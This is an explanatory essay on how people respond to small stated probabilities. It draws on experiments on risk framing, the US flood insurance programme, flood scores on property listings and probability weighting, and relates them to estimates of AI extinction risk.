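Some people may disregard a tiny probability because they cannot tell whether it is large or small. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people figures for the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. People barely distinguished between plants whose risks differed by orders of magnitude. They did better only when given fairly rich context, including comparisons with other risks, such as death in a car accident.

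The researchers explain this with the psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea of evaluability. A number affects people's judgement only if they have some sense of what would count as high or low. A tourist, for example, can read a price in an unfamiliar currency and still not know whether lunch is expensive.

Comparing a small risk with a familiar one gives readers a scale. An American's chance of dying in a car accident is roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. A plant that gives its neighbours a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death is a tenth as dangerous to them as the roads, and one that gives them a 1 in 10 million chance is a thousandth as dangerous. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend presenting scenarios along the probability scale, so that people can draw on their feelings about risks they know.

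Comparisons can lower concern as well as raise it. Someone who learns that the plant is a thousandth as dangerous as driving may sensibly decide to stop thinking about it. Comparisons are therefore better for testing whether people understand a probability than for testing whether it will move them to act. People who want more protection against rare disasters have usually preferred a different method, which can only increase the stated probability.

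### Stating the chance over a longer span

Restating a 1% yearly chance of a flood as a 26% chance over 30 years might lift it above people's cut-off for ignoring a risk. Kunreuther and Slovic suggested this method in 1977, using a 22% chance over 25 years as their example.

The next year, Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to seat belts. They estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or 40,000 trips, those risks come to about 1% and 33%. They gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. In the single-trip group, 10% said they would change their use of seat belts, compared with 39% in the lifetime group. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

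This experiment cannot show how much the time span mattered, because the researchers also told the single-trip group that the risk was so small that belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group that belts were "quite important". Some people may simply have agreed with what they read. The experiment also measured only whether people intended to wear belts. In their 1985 paper, Slovic and colleagues mention more recent work suggesting that radio and television messages about lifetime risk can increase actual belt use.

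Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher tested the method on floods in 2006, without the added arguments. People rated the danger higher when told there was a 33% chance of a flood within 40 years than when told there was a 1% chance in one year, although the risk is the same. The study measured how people judged the danger, not whether they would spend money to reduce it.

Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, asked people to make that decision, in six experiments. In the first, each participant had $95 and a 1% chance in each round of losing $45, which she could avoid by paying 45 cents. The researchers told half the participants about the 1% chance and the other half about the 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds. One participant in a hundred played for real money. In the next four experiments, the loss was flood damage and the payment was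 an insurance premium. Insurance cost exactly the expected loss in these comparisons:

| Participants | Insured, told the one-round chance | Gain from stating 26% over 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 58% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 62% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, losses carried forward | 56% | 12.5 points |
| Residents of flood-prone counties | 72% | 5.7 points |

The gain generally lasted through 15 rounds, even though participants learned after each one whether the loss had occurred. This feedback could have eroded the gain, because people who learn about risks from experience tend to underweight rare events. Insurance seems like a waste after every dry year. When the researchers nearly tripled the premium, purchases fell by only about ten points, and the longer span increased them as much as before.

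The most relevant result, from people in flood-prone counties, is also the weakest, with a gain less than half that in the other experiments. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that so many of these people bought insurance anyway that few remained to persuade, but that explains only part of the gap. In the main flood experiment, about two fifths of those who would otherwise have gone without cover bought it with the longer span, compared with only about a fifth in the flood-prone counties. The gain in those counties also disappeared in the round after a flood, apparently because people who had been insured when it struck then dropped their cover.

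Stating the risk as a 5% chance over five years increased purchases by 14 points compared with the yearly figure, but extending the span to 10, 30 or 200 years produced no further increase that the researchers could distinguish from chance. When the risk was stated over five or ten years, purchases dipped in the round just after that period ended. Some people seem to have thought they were safe because they had gone five years without a flood.

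In the last experiment, Chaudhry and colleagues gave people the same cumulative chance over either 10 or 200 years. For figures below 50%, the two groups behaved much alike, even though a 10% chance works out to about 1% a year over 10 years and about 0.05% a year over 200. People had responded to the size of the percentage and largely overlooked a twentyfold difference in the risk. Whoever chooses the time span can therefore make people more or less concerned without saying anything false. Giving both the yearly and the 30-year figure is fairer, and it kept about half of the gain in the flood-prone counties.

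Stating the risk over a longer period also fails for the rarest risks. A 0.1% yearly chance is only 1% over ten years, and fewer than 40% of people who saw that figure bought insurance. The 0.38% median chance of extinction from AI that forecasters gave in 2022 already covers the 78 years to 2100. Few people would find a longer period relevant, and the yearly chance would be 1 in 20,000.

Another way to bring the probability above the cut-off is to combine several unlikely risks in one policy or programme. Bundling raised demand for insurance in the 1977 experiments but lowered it in a 1979 study by Schoemaker and Kunreuther.

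### Whether ignoring small risks makes sense

Kunreuther and Slovic regarded ignoring small risks as partly reasonable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and someone who took every remote danger seriously would get nothing else done. Slovic and colleagues give falling lifts, bursting dams and exploding televisions as examples of threats people ignore to get on with life.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) argue in *Neglecting Disaster* that a rational person will not spend time or money finding out the true probability of a rare event if she expects to gain too little from knowing it. Suppose the homeowner has no flood map. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that her house has the 1% yearly risk and that otherwise it is safe. If it does have that risk, the low wall would leave her $170 a year better off, so finding out is worth an average of $17 a year to her. If finding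 out costs $100, it is worthwhile if she plans to stay for 30 years but not if she plans to stay for one. A free flood map saves most of this time and money, which is a good reason for an agency to publish the probability even if many people ignore it.

However, limited attention does not justify ignoring risks on the basis of probability alone. A 0.1% chance of losing $500 has an expected loss of 50 cents and is not worth thinking about. The same chance of losing a $300,000 house has an expected loss of $300, and the owner may be unable to recover if the loss occurs. Ignored risks also add up. Someone who dismisses 100 independent dangers, each with a 0.1% chance of happening this year, has a 9.5% chance of suffering at least one.

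Going without a seat belt is a poor example of sensibly ignoring a small risk. At today's official value of a life, avoiding a 1 in 3.5 million chance of death on a trip is worth about $4. A belt that removed only a quarter of that risk would be worth about $1 a trip, and it takes a few seconds to fasten. It also takes little attention, because a driver who decides once to make it a habit need not think about accidents again. Slovic and colleagues are more sympathetic to the driver. They contrast her view of a single trip with a safety official's view of all the country's trips. At the 163 billion trips a year they used, the same risk per trip comes to about 47,000 deaths a year.

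Organizations that manage dangers professionally have less excuse than a busy householder for treating a low probability as zero, but *High Stakes Decision Making* mentions the chemical industry's estimates before the 1984 Bhopal accident alongside people who dismissed the risk from a nuclear waste site near their homes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that psychological biases are strongest for catastrophic accidents, and that insurers can sometimes correct these biases, including at AI companies, by monitoring clients and charging more for greater risks.

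One person or institution can therefore consider the risk on behalf of many people. Kunreuther and Slovic suggested that insurance agents first teach homeowners about flood risk. If that failed, they thought banks might need to require disaster insurance as a condition of a mortgage.

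## What flood insurance shows about stated risk

American law requires owners with federally backed mortgages to buy flood insurance if their property is in a zone where FEMA puts the chance of flooding at 1% or more a year. Owners outside the zone can choose whether to buy it. The government has published flood probabilities for decades and keeps records of who buys its insurance. Those records probably provide the largest field test of whether a stated probability leads people to protect themselves.

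### The programme and its 1% line

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, after private insurers had stayed out of the business. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) says the insurers lacked accurate information about flood risk and thought many owners would refuse to pay a fair price.

A community joins the programme by adopting FEMA's flood map and enforcing minimum building standards in the zone above the 1% line, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* explains. Its property owners can then buy federal flood insurance, whichever side of the line they live on. More than 22,000 communities take part. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) reports 4.55 million federal policies in May 2026, plus about 643,000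 private ones.

Congress has kept the National Flood Insurance Program going since 2017 with 35 short-term renewals. It let the programme lapse from 1 October to 12 November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?*. During a lapse, FEMA has no authority to write new policies. The programme's current authority expires in December 2026, according to Hemenway (2026), *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*.

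About 43% of properties inside the high-risk zone have flood insurance, against 2% of those outside. These estimates come from *Flood Insurance*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO calls the purchase requirement the main reason people buy. The difference in coverage can't prove that, because houses inside the zone also face a higher average risk and their buyers receive documents about it. Using older GAO data, Gallagher calculated that 97% of policyholders had bought by choice, and he described the law as poorly enforced. A better test would compare houses with yearly flood risks of 0.9% and 1.1%, which differ in little except whether the requirement applies.

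### How the line hides the risk

The 1% line separates some houses with nearly equal risks and groups together others with very different risks. The purchase rule treats a house with a 1.1% yearly chance of flooding the same as one with a 4% chance, though if a flood would do $80,000 of damage to either, their expected losses are $880 and $3,200 a year.

A flood map tells the owner of a house with a 0.9% risk only that the house is outside the zone. If 10 of every 100 houses outside the zone have a 0.9% risk and the other 90 have a 0.01% risk, the average is about 0.1%. An owner who assumes her risk is average is reasoning sensibly from the map, but she underestimates her risk by a factor of about nine. She makes this error because the map doesn't show her probability, whereas some people in laboratory experiments dismissed small probabilities that they were shown.

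Nobody requires people outside the official flood zones to buy cover, which can also make flooding seem like someone else's problem, as Yu (2026) writes in *Not in a FEMA Flood Zone?*. GAO estimates that about 13 million high-risk properties lie outside these zones, partly because FEMA's maps generally leave out flooding from heavy rain. This is why 86% of all high-risk properties had no federal cover in April 2026, even though uptake inside the zones was much higher than 14%. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Uninsured homes in flood-prone areas pose growing credit risk* that the credit-rating firm Moody's put possible losses outside the zones at between $375 billion and $1 trillion.

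The 13 million comes from the private modelling firm First Street, whose model puts about 1.7 times as many properties at a 1% yearly risk as FEMA's maps do. If First Street overstates flood risk, as two states now allege in court, GAO's figure is too high as well. But FEMA's maps are known to leave out rain, so at least some of the difference must be real.

### Purchases rise after a flood and then fade

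If owners acted on the official probability, a new flood would change their behaviour very little. Gallagher tested this with federal policy records and presidential disaster declarations, comparing insurance policies per person in flooded communities with the level in the year before the flood. Given a community's geography, whether it floods in a particular year is largely a matter of chance, so the change after a flood can reasonably be attributed to the flood.

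Flood insurance purchases rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above the earlier level. They then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish them from the level before the flood. These increases are relative, so in a town where 10 of every 100 households had insurance, a 9% rise means about one more insured household per 100.

Price does not explain the jump, because FEMA set its rates nationally during the period and a flood did not raise the premium of the house it hit. The stated probability hardly changed either, because FEMA had revised very few community maps since the 1970s and early 1980s.

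Owners also didn't learn much that was new. Suppose a county had large floods in eight of the past 50 years, or 16%. After one more the next year, the rate is nine in 51, or just under 18%. For someone who remembers only the past ten years, with one earlier flood, the rate doubles from 10% to 20%, then falls back once they forget the latest flood. Gallagher found that insurance purchases fit this kind of short memory far better than they fit use of the full record.

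Insurance purchases may decline after a flood because people forget it, or because they move away and are replaced by people who never experienced it. Purchases fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed high for longer in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers contribute to the decline. But counties with many new arrivals did not differ clearly from counties with few. The policy records cover whole communities, so they can't show whether the person who dropped a policy was the one who had bought it.

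Television coverage also led people to buy flood insurance. In communities that had not flooded but received the same local stations as a flooded one, purchases rose by about a third as much as in the flooded one, and the effect lasted six years. Within a television market, the increase didn't depend on distance from the flood or on whether the viewers' community had a similar flood history, although a similar history would have made the news more relevant. Some of these viewers may have bought more insurance than they needed.

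Gallagher (2014), a summary of this work, contrasts floods with a cluster of cancer cases examined in an earlier study. The cancer cases all occurred within three years, and people's response was consistent with the full record. Floods are spread over decades, and owners give less weight to the old ones even though the zones on flood maps already reflect that history.

### When the map or the price changes

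Redrawing a flood map changes a house's official flood risk but not its actual risk. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) cites studies suggesting that both map changes and laws that make sellers disclose flood risk can affect house prices. It is hard to tell why map changes affect prices, because a house added to a flood zone gets a warning and an insurance bill at the same time. Even a buyer who ignores the stated probability would offer less for a house that costs $1,000 a year more to insure. Updating a community's map can take five years or more.

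FEMA's newer pricing method, Risk Rating 2.0, calculates each premium from the flood risk of the individual property. About 66% of premiums rose in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress limits the yearly increase to 18% for a main home, so premiums can take years to reflect the full risk. An $800 premium that should be $2,400 would take seven years to reach that level. GAO estimated that 95% of policies might not reach their full price until 2037.

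More accurate prices can leave fewer people insured. ABC News' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don't have it* (2026) links the fall in purchases to the federal programme's rising prices. The number of federal policies fell from 5.5 million in 2010 to 4.5 million in 2026, but that period includes many years before the reform. GAO found that growth in private insurance offset the decline. Some owners have dropped flood insurance altogether, and others have just switched insurers.

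The programme long put affordability first, so its premiums did not cover its claims, and it has borrowed $36.5 billion from the Treasury since 2005, GAO reported in 2023. The dispute over insurance costs continues in court. Frank (2026) reports in *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs* that Justice Department lawyers were defending a FEMA flood policy against a Republican effort to cut those costs.

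### Flood scores on house listings

The best evidence that a stated probability can change what people do comes from an experiment on house hunters, which the property website Redfin ran in late 2020 with 17.5 million users. A randomly chosen group also saw First Street's flood score on every listing, from 1 (minimal) to 10 (extreme), and the house's chance of flooding over 30 years. The information appeared about two thirds of the way down the page. Users could not filter by it, and sellers did not know about it.

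Fairweather and colleagues found that the information most affected people who had been looking at risky houses. After two months, the flood risk of the homes they viewed had fallen by 12%. Redfin reports that users who had been viewing homes with an average score of 9.5 moved to homes averaging 8.5, which is still near the top of the scale. Offers changed much more. People who had begun with high-risk houses made offers on homes with flood scores about 57% lower than those chosen by similar users without the information. That result covers only people who used a Redfin agent, because the researchers could not see other offers. The information did not change how many people made offers or bought through Redfin.

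The effects were largest for houses that First Street rated as high-risk but FEMA's maps did not, which make up about 2.5% of American homes. Buyers had apparently assumed that houses outside FEMA's flood zones were safe, and many looked elsewhere once they saw a figure for the house itself. This suggests that few people outside the zones buy flood insurance partly because they haven't seen a figure for their own risk, since people who habitually dismissed such risks would have ignored the score too. Users in Republican and Democratic counties responded similarly.

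High-risk houses also sold for about $7,000, or 1.7%, less when all their Redfin viewers saw the score than when none did. Redfin users made up only about 8% of the market, so the researchers scaled this up and estimated that prices would fall by $85,000, or 21%, if every buyer had the information. They consider the $85,000 close to the average federal flood claim of $66,000. But the claim is the cost of a flood that has happened, and a buyer should multiply it by the chance of a flood. At a 3% discount rate, an $85,000 price cut makes sense only if the house has nearly a 4% chance of a $66,000 flood every year, indefinitely. Some of these houses may be that risky. The scaling-up is still the weakest step, because it assumes that each additional informed buyer lowers the price by the same amount.

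Realtor.com, a competing site, reported in July 2026 that shoppers in some of the most expensive markets kept considering high-risk homes over safer ones nearby (*Climate Risk Isn't Stopping Home Buyers*). This is less encouraging than Redfin's finding but compatible with it. Redfin's test measured how far the information shifted people's choices, and a buyer can be somewhat influenced by risk information and still want a home with a sea view.

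Owners seem harder to persuade than buyers. Fairweather and colleagues describe a survey experiment by Conell-Price and Mulder (2024) in which owners who underestimated their own flood risk did not change their minds when told First Street's estimate. Owners who believe a bad score have to accept that their home is worth less, whereas buyers can choose another house.

A buyer who chooses a safer house doesn't prevent flood damage, because someone else will live in the risky one. The scores reduce total losses only if they discourage building in dangerous places or lead owners to protect existing homes. Matthew Kahn, who worked on the experiment, expects owners to respond this way. He argues that well-informed buyers give sellers a reason to upgrade their homes, and that showing imperfect data is better than showing none, USC Dornsife reports.

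### Zillow's retreat and the lawsuits

Zillow, another property website, added First Street's climate risk scores to its listings in September 2024 and removed them late in 2025. According to RISMedia (2025), the California Regional Multiple Listing Service had complained about the accuracy of the flood models, and agents had said that the scores put buyers off. Zillow said it was adapting to the varying requirements of listing services, but Real Estate News' *Why did Zillow remove climate data from its home listings?* (2025) reports that the California service said it had made no new rule about climate data, and that Zillow removed the scores nationwide. Buyers can still follow a link to First Street's website and look up the score there.

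Nebraska sued First Street in August 2026, and Florida followed in October. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* alleges that the firm presents speculative predictions as facts, that its predictions are well above historical claims, and that it refuses as a rule to correct scores that owners dispute. Some of the criticism has merit. First Street publishes its scores without uncertainty ranges, and flood models become less reliable at finer scales, as Kaufman and Roston (2026) note in *Florida AG Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores*. But both problems would exist whether the scores were too high or too low, and the people suing and complaining represent sellers' interests. A buyer who overpaid for a house whose risk score was too low may not find out for 20 years.

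Communities can appeal FEMA's flood maps, but according to Fairweather and colleagues, that process also lets local politicians and businesses influence where the flood-zone boundaries are drawn. No seller complained to Redfin during its experiment, when sellers could not see the scores. Opposition grew after the scores became public and began to affect sales, so stated probabilities may need more protection from pressure when they influence people's decisions.

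### Why so few people buy

Price is the obvious explanation. In Gallagher's period, most owners paid 30 to 40% more than the damage the programme expected, to cover its running costs. But the programme set premiums for broad zones, so the same premium could be too high for one house's risk and too low for another's. Suppose half the houses in a zone expect losses of $200 a year and half expect $1,000. The average is $600, and a 35% surcharge makes the premium $810. Owners of the safer houses have good reason to refuse, while owners of the riskier houses pay less than their expected losses. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) found strong evidence that the programme attracts riskier customers in this way because it doesn't use all the available information on risk.

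Price still cannot explain most of the gap in coverage. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (Wagner, 2022) found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk zones bought insurance, even though premiums averaged only two thirds of their own expected costs. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), a study of 153 counties in Georgia over three decades, also found that purchases respond only weakly to price.

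Tight budgets could produce the same weak response, since a family that can't spare $800 may not have $600 either. But they fit Gallagher's results less well. After a flood, both the victims and viewers elsewhere in the television market buy more insurance, even though the flood doesn't make the victims richer and hardly changes the other viewers' budgets. Tight budgets probably keep some poor households from buying insurance but don't explain why so many others go without it.

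Some people may expect the government to rescue them, an expectation Trout calls charity hazard. GAO says consumers tend to overestimate federal aid. In practice, owners can get low-interest loans, which they must repay, and cash for temporary needs such as interim housing. Others think their homeowner's policy covers floods, but most such policies exclude them. Stating the flood probability more vividly would not help someone who already believes she is insured.

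People's beliefs about their own risk are the most persuasive explanation for the rest. Wagner found that buyers and non-buyers differed in visible features, such as how well their houses were built to withstand flooding, but found no sign that they differed in private knowledge of their risk. Non-buyers therefore don't appear to know something reassuring about their houses that FEMA doesn't. Many seem to be too optimistic, or not to think about floods at all. The jump in purchases after a flood also suggests this.

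### Whether insured owners also protect their homes

Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2019), in *Protecting against disaster risks*, examined whether insurance makes homeowners in flood-prone parts of New York City careless about prevention. Owners with flood insurance were more likely than uninsured ones to have protected their homes in advance.

Insurance may not have caused these precautions, since a cautious person may buy a policy and also move her boiler upstairs, and would have moved the boiler anyway. The result still counts against the fear that wider insurance would lead to widespread neglect. It is weaker evidence about people who insure only because a bank requires it, since they may be no more cautious than average.

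Insurance pricing also affects investment in prevention. Trout lists ways insurers can limit carelessness, including deductibles, inspections and premiums that match each customer's risk. A fully insured owner saves money by building a flood wall only if the wall lowers her premium. Risk Rating 2.0 should therefore encourage prevention more than the old zones did, provided that its premiums account for the wall.

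Few owners can keep out a large regional flood on their own. Much of the prevention in the American programme comes from its building standards, which apply in the high-risk zone whether or not an owner buys a policy. FEMA also offers lower premiums in communities that exceed the minimum standards, but Gallagher found that very few had joined that scheme and that a recent flood did not make communities more likely to join.

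### A shared risk with no past cases

The Redfin test's success depended on buyers being able to choose a safer house nearby. They gave up a little convenience and got all of the benefit themselves. Someone who believes a 10% p(doom) has no comparable way to avoid a global catastrophe, so her failure to act is weak evidence that she ignores the number.

The evidence about attention transfers better. Gallagher's television viewers responded to disasters that had struck other people, so a community need not suffer a catastrophe before it acts. But those viewers had seen footage of actual floods. A warning about an event that has never happened has no such footage, and its effect may fade even sooner than that of the flood coverage, which lasted six years. Gallagher suggests locking in insurance after a flood through multi-year contracts or automatic renewal. For a shared risk, the counterpart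 would be a law or a long-term budget passed while people are still worried.

The purchase rule also shows that a probability can change behaviour without convincing each person it affects. The Netherlands applies the same idea to prevention by setting flood standards for its dikes. Both countries can draw on long records of water levels, and critics can compare a flood model with later insurance claims, as Nebraska has done with First Street's. Nobody can check a p(doom) this way, because there are no past human extinctions to compare it with. A legislator who wanted to base a rule on one would need some other reason to prefer 10% to 0.38%, and the companies that had to pay for the rule would have a strong incentive to ask for that reason.

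## How people weight probabilities, and what that does to prevention

Psychologists measure how much weight people give a stated probability by asking them to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students compare gambles, such as a 5% chance of losing $100, with a series of sure losses. The typical student found a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $84.

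Assuming people take small sums of money at face value, these students gave a 5% chance a weight of 8% and a 95% chance a weight of 84%. They reacted too strongly to unlikely losses and too weakly to likely ones. On a graph of weight against probability, the results form a backwards S, which is steep near zero, shallow in the middle and steep again near 100%. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the shape to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that people judge a probability by its distance from impossibility or certainty, and a change matters less to them the farther it is from both.

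Several formulas produce this curve. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a widely used one from assumptions about which gambles people treat as equally good:

**w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a)**

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it gets in a decision, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 1, the weight equals the probability. The smaller a is, the flatter the middle of the curve. For any a below 1, people overweight probabilities below about 37% and underweight higher ones.

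Prelec illustrated the function with a = 0.65. For a 1% risk, −ln p is 4.61. Raising that to the power 0.65 gives 2.70, and exp(−2.70) is 0.067, so a person with this function acts as though the risk were 6.7%.

### What a one-point cut is worth

The same function shows how much of the weight disappears when prevention lowers a risk by one percentage point:

| Cut in risk | Weight before | Weight after | Points of weight removed |
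|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0 | 6.7% | 0 | 6.7 |
| 2% to 1% | 8.8% | 6.7% | 2.1 |
| 10% to 9% | 17.9% | 17.0% | 0.9 |
| 30% to 29% | 32.4% | 31.7% | 0.7 |
| 100% to 99% | 100% | 95.1% | 4.9 |

All five cuts are worth the same under the expected-value rule, but with these weights the first is worth more than seven times the third. *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (Tversky and Wakker, 1995) describes the general pattern that an event has more impact when it turns impossibility into possibility, or possibility into certainty, than when it only makes a possibility more likely.

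People's worry about a risk depends on the height of the probability weighting curve, but the amount they would pay to reduce the risk partially depends on the curve's slope. Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% acts as though it were 18%. A programme that lowers the risk to 9% cuts it by a tenth, but reduces the weight she gives it by only a twentieth. She can therefore be more frightened than a 10% risk warrants and still see little point in the programme.

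A person who follows Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting function undervalues a cut in a 10% risk only slightly, counting one percentage point as 0.9. But she may strongly prefer a policy that promises to eliminate a smaller danger, even if it saves no more lives. Applying the function to extinction is an extrapolation, because Tversky and Kahneman's gambles involved no more than $400.

Weighting also changes how risks add up across people. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will be harmed. If each person faces a 1% chance, their weighted probabilities add up to 6.7 people harmed. If two people face a 50% chance each and the rest face none, the total is 0.9. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, show that concentrating a risk on a few people minimizes this total, and suggest that this helps explain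 why the US military draft gave some age groups a higher chance of selection than others. A politician who responded to these weighted risks would likewise spend more on a danger that gives everyone a small chance of harm than on one that gives a few people a large chance. Heidari and colleagues offer their model as an interpretation of existing policies and did not test it.

### When people prevent too little

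*When Risk Perception Gets in the Way* (Baillon, Bleichrodt, Emirmahmutoglu and colleagues, 2022) compares two people with the same tastes, one who takes probabilities at face value and one who weights them. The first values prevention by the full drop in probability, but the second multiplies that drop by the slope of her weighting function, w. Where the slope is below 1, she undervalues prevention.

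She therefore does too little prevention when her twin would choose to leave a middling risk, and too much when the twin would leave a risk close to zero or to certainty. If prevention costs her the same whether or not the disaster happens, the boundaries between too little and too much are the probabilities where the slope of her weighting function is 1. Measurements in 30 countries put these at about 8% and 84% on average. Prelec's function with a = 0.65 gives 7% and 83%.

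The boundaries move down when prevention costs money that the person would miss more after a disaster, so she also does too little about some lower-probability risks. A more severe loss generally has the same effect, even though severe losses are the ones most worth preventing.

For a 1% risk, the prediction depends on which curve one uses. Baillon and colleagues also examine a simpler function, a straight line that jumps at zero and at 100%. Its slope is below 1 everywhere in between, so it predicts too little prevention at every probability. Take the homeowner's two walls. The low wall, at $150 a year, cuts her risk from 1% to 0.6%, and the extra height, at $250 more, cuts it to 0.4%:

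| | Expected loss removed | Value on Prelec's curve | Value on a line with slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | $320 | $936 | $192 |
| Extra height | $160 | $608 | $96 |

If she weights probabilities by Prelec's curve, she builds the higher wall, which isn't worth the money. With the straight line, she makes the right choice at these prices, but she would refuse a $250 low wall that would save her $320. So knowing that people weight probabilities is not enough to predict whether they will protect themselves against a rare disaster.

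Some experimental evidence shows that people put too little effort into preventing losses. According to *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity*, Masuda and Lee found this whatever the timing of the loss, and suggested probability weighting as an explanation because standard theory did not fit. *The prevention puzzle* (2022) lists two other possible causes, loss aversion and prudence (the wish to keep money in reserve when the future is uncertain).

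Weighting may also misdirect the money people do spend. Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *MORSHED*, gave 145 students 24 units of defence to distribute over the links of a computer network, and paid them for keeping an attacker out. In the first network, a student who took the probabilities at face value would have concentrated her defences on the one critical link, but only 27% of students did. Prelec's function predicts this, because it exaggerates what the first unit of defence achieves on an undefended link. However, 71% of students also defended a link in a second network that was not worth defending under any version of the function. Many people seem to like spreading their resources, so the first result doesn't show how much of the error came from weighting.

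### Insurance that might not pay

People's dislike of probabilistic insurance, which has a small chance of not paying a claim, is better evidence that they undervalue partial protection. Standard theory implies that a buyer should want a discount of roughly 1% on a flood policy with a 1% chance of not paying her claim. *Probabilistic Insurance* (Wakker, Thaler and Tversky, 1997) reports surveys in which people demanded discounts of more than 20%.

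Prelec's function predicts a discount of about that size. Ordinary insurance lowers the homeowner's chance of an uncompensated flood from 1% to zero, which removes 6.7 points of weight. The unreliable policy lowers the chance to 0.01%, which still has a weight of 1.4%, so it removes only 5.3 points, or 22% less.

The surveys involved no real policies, but *An Incentive-Compatible Experiment on Probabilistic Insurance* (2020) tested the same idea with real money. Its 181 participants offered much less for insurance as the risk of default rose.

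Baillon and colleagues point out that most prevention resembles probabilistic insurance, since it lowers a risk without removing it. A homeowner who wants a fifth off the price of a policy that fails one time in a hundred is unlikely to put much value on the low wall, which stops only four floods in ten. She might value it more if the builder told her that it ended all flooding from one nearby stream, just as the students preferred a vaccine described as giving complete protection against one of two strains.

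### Paying for a larger cut

To value safety, economists often ask people what they would pay for a stated reduction in their risk of death. In theory, the amount should be nearly proportional to the reduction when the reduction is small, so people should pay almost five times as much for a reduction five times as large. Their answers typically rise much less than that. The US Environmental Protection Agency, describing a research project it funded from 1996, called this one of the most significant ways such surveys violate economic theory.

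*How Much Will People Pay for Longevity* (Krupnick, 2001) reports a Canadian survey in which the value of a statistical life ranged from C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million, depending on the size of the risk reduction. Suppose someone would pay C$380 to lower her risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, which implies a value of C$3.8 million. At the same value, she should pay about C$1,900 for a reduction five times as large. If that larger reduction implies a value of only C$1.2 million, she would pay C$600.

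Probability weighting can't explain this, because the weighting curve is almost straight over a short stretch. For someone with a 10% chance of dying within ten years, Prelec's function makes a cut of half a percentage point worth five times as much as a cut of a tenth of a point, just as the standard theory does. A more likely explanation is that people don't register the difference between two small numbers and instead name a price for some extra safety in general. They likewise could barely tell apart chemical plants with very different accident risks.

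Pictures may help people match what they would pay to the size of a risk reduction. In a study by Corso, Hammitt and Graham, people who saw the risk as dots on a page offered amounts that tracked the size of the reduction much more closely than did people who saw no picture. The researchers had earlier presented preliminary results at a 1999 EPA workshop, according to EPA's *Proceedings for Session 1* (1999).

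This insensitivity is a problem for anyone who uses such surveys to justify spending. A programme may look three times as valuable when the survey asks about a tiny reduction in risk as when it asks about a larger one.

### Rare events that people read about or live through

Overweighting seems to contradict the evidence from flood insurance. If the homeowner gave a 1% chance of losing $80,000 a weight of 6.7%, they would pay nearly $5,400 a year to insure against it. Yet more than half of the properties in high-risk flood zones have no flood insurance.

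One reason is that the curve is unreliable so close to zero. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether, and that their formula fits well between 5% and 95%. Their students' answers at 1% are also erratic. The typical student would accept a sure loss of $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200, and a sure loss of $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400. These answers imply weights of 1.5% and 3.5%, both well below 6.7%. The curve also doesn't describe people who dismiss risks below some cut-off without weighing them.

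Still, people often overweight a rare event when it is described to them. In an experiment for her doctoral thesis, Emirmahmutoglu offered people bets of €300 on which numbered ticket would come out of a bag. She compared how they valued chances of 0.5% to 3% that they had to judge for themselves with how they valued known odds. About a third of people treated the two almost alike, and the rest overweighted the rare events, some to an extreme degree. She found no group that neglected the rare events. She cautions that her instructions described every event explicitly, whereas in ordinary life people may be unaware that an event is possible.

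People who learn about a risk from experience tend to make the opposite mistake. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. When people read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, which amounts to buying insurance. Others had to discover the odds by clicking two buttons as often as they liked and seeing what each produced. Only 28% of them took the sure loss.

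Part of the explanation is bad sampling. Most people clicked only about 15 times, and someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. A homeowner with a 1% yearly flood risk is even less likely to see a loss, with a 90% chance of no flood in ten years.

A person can overweight a 1% risk when she reads about it and underweight the same risk in her daily life. Flood maps describe the risk to homeowners, but homeowners learn most of what they know about floods from experience. Many buy insurance just after a flood, which suggests that experience usually influences them more than descriptions do. Nobody can have lived through human extinction, so people who judged its risk by experience alone would always put it at zero.

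### When the outcome is frightening

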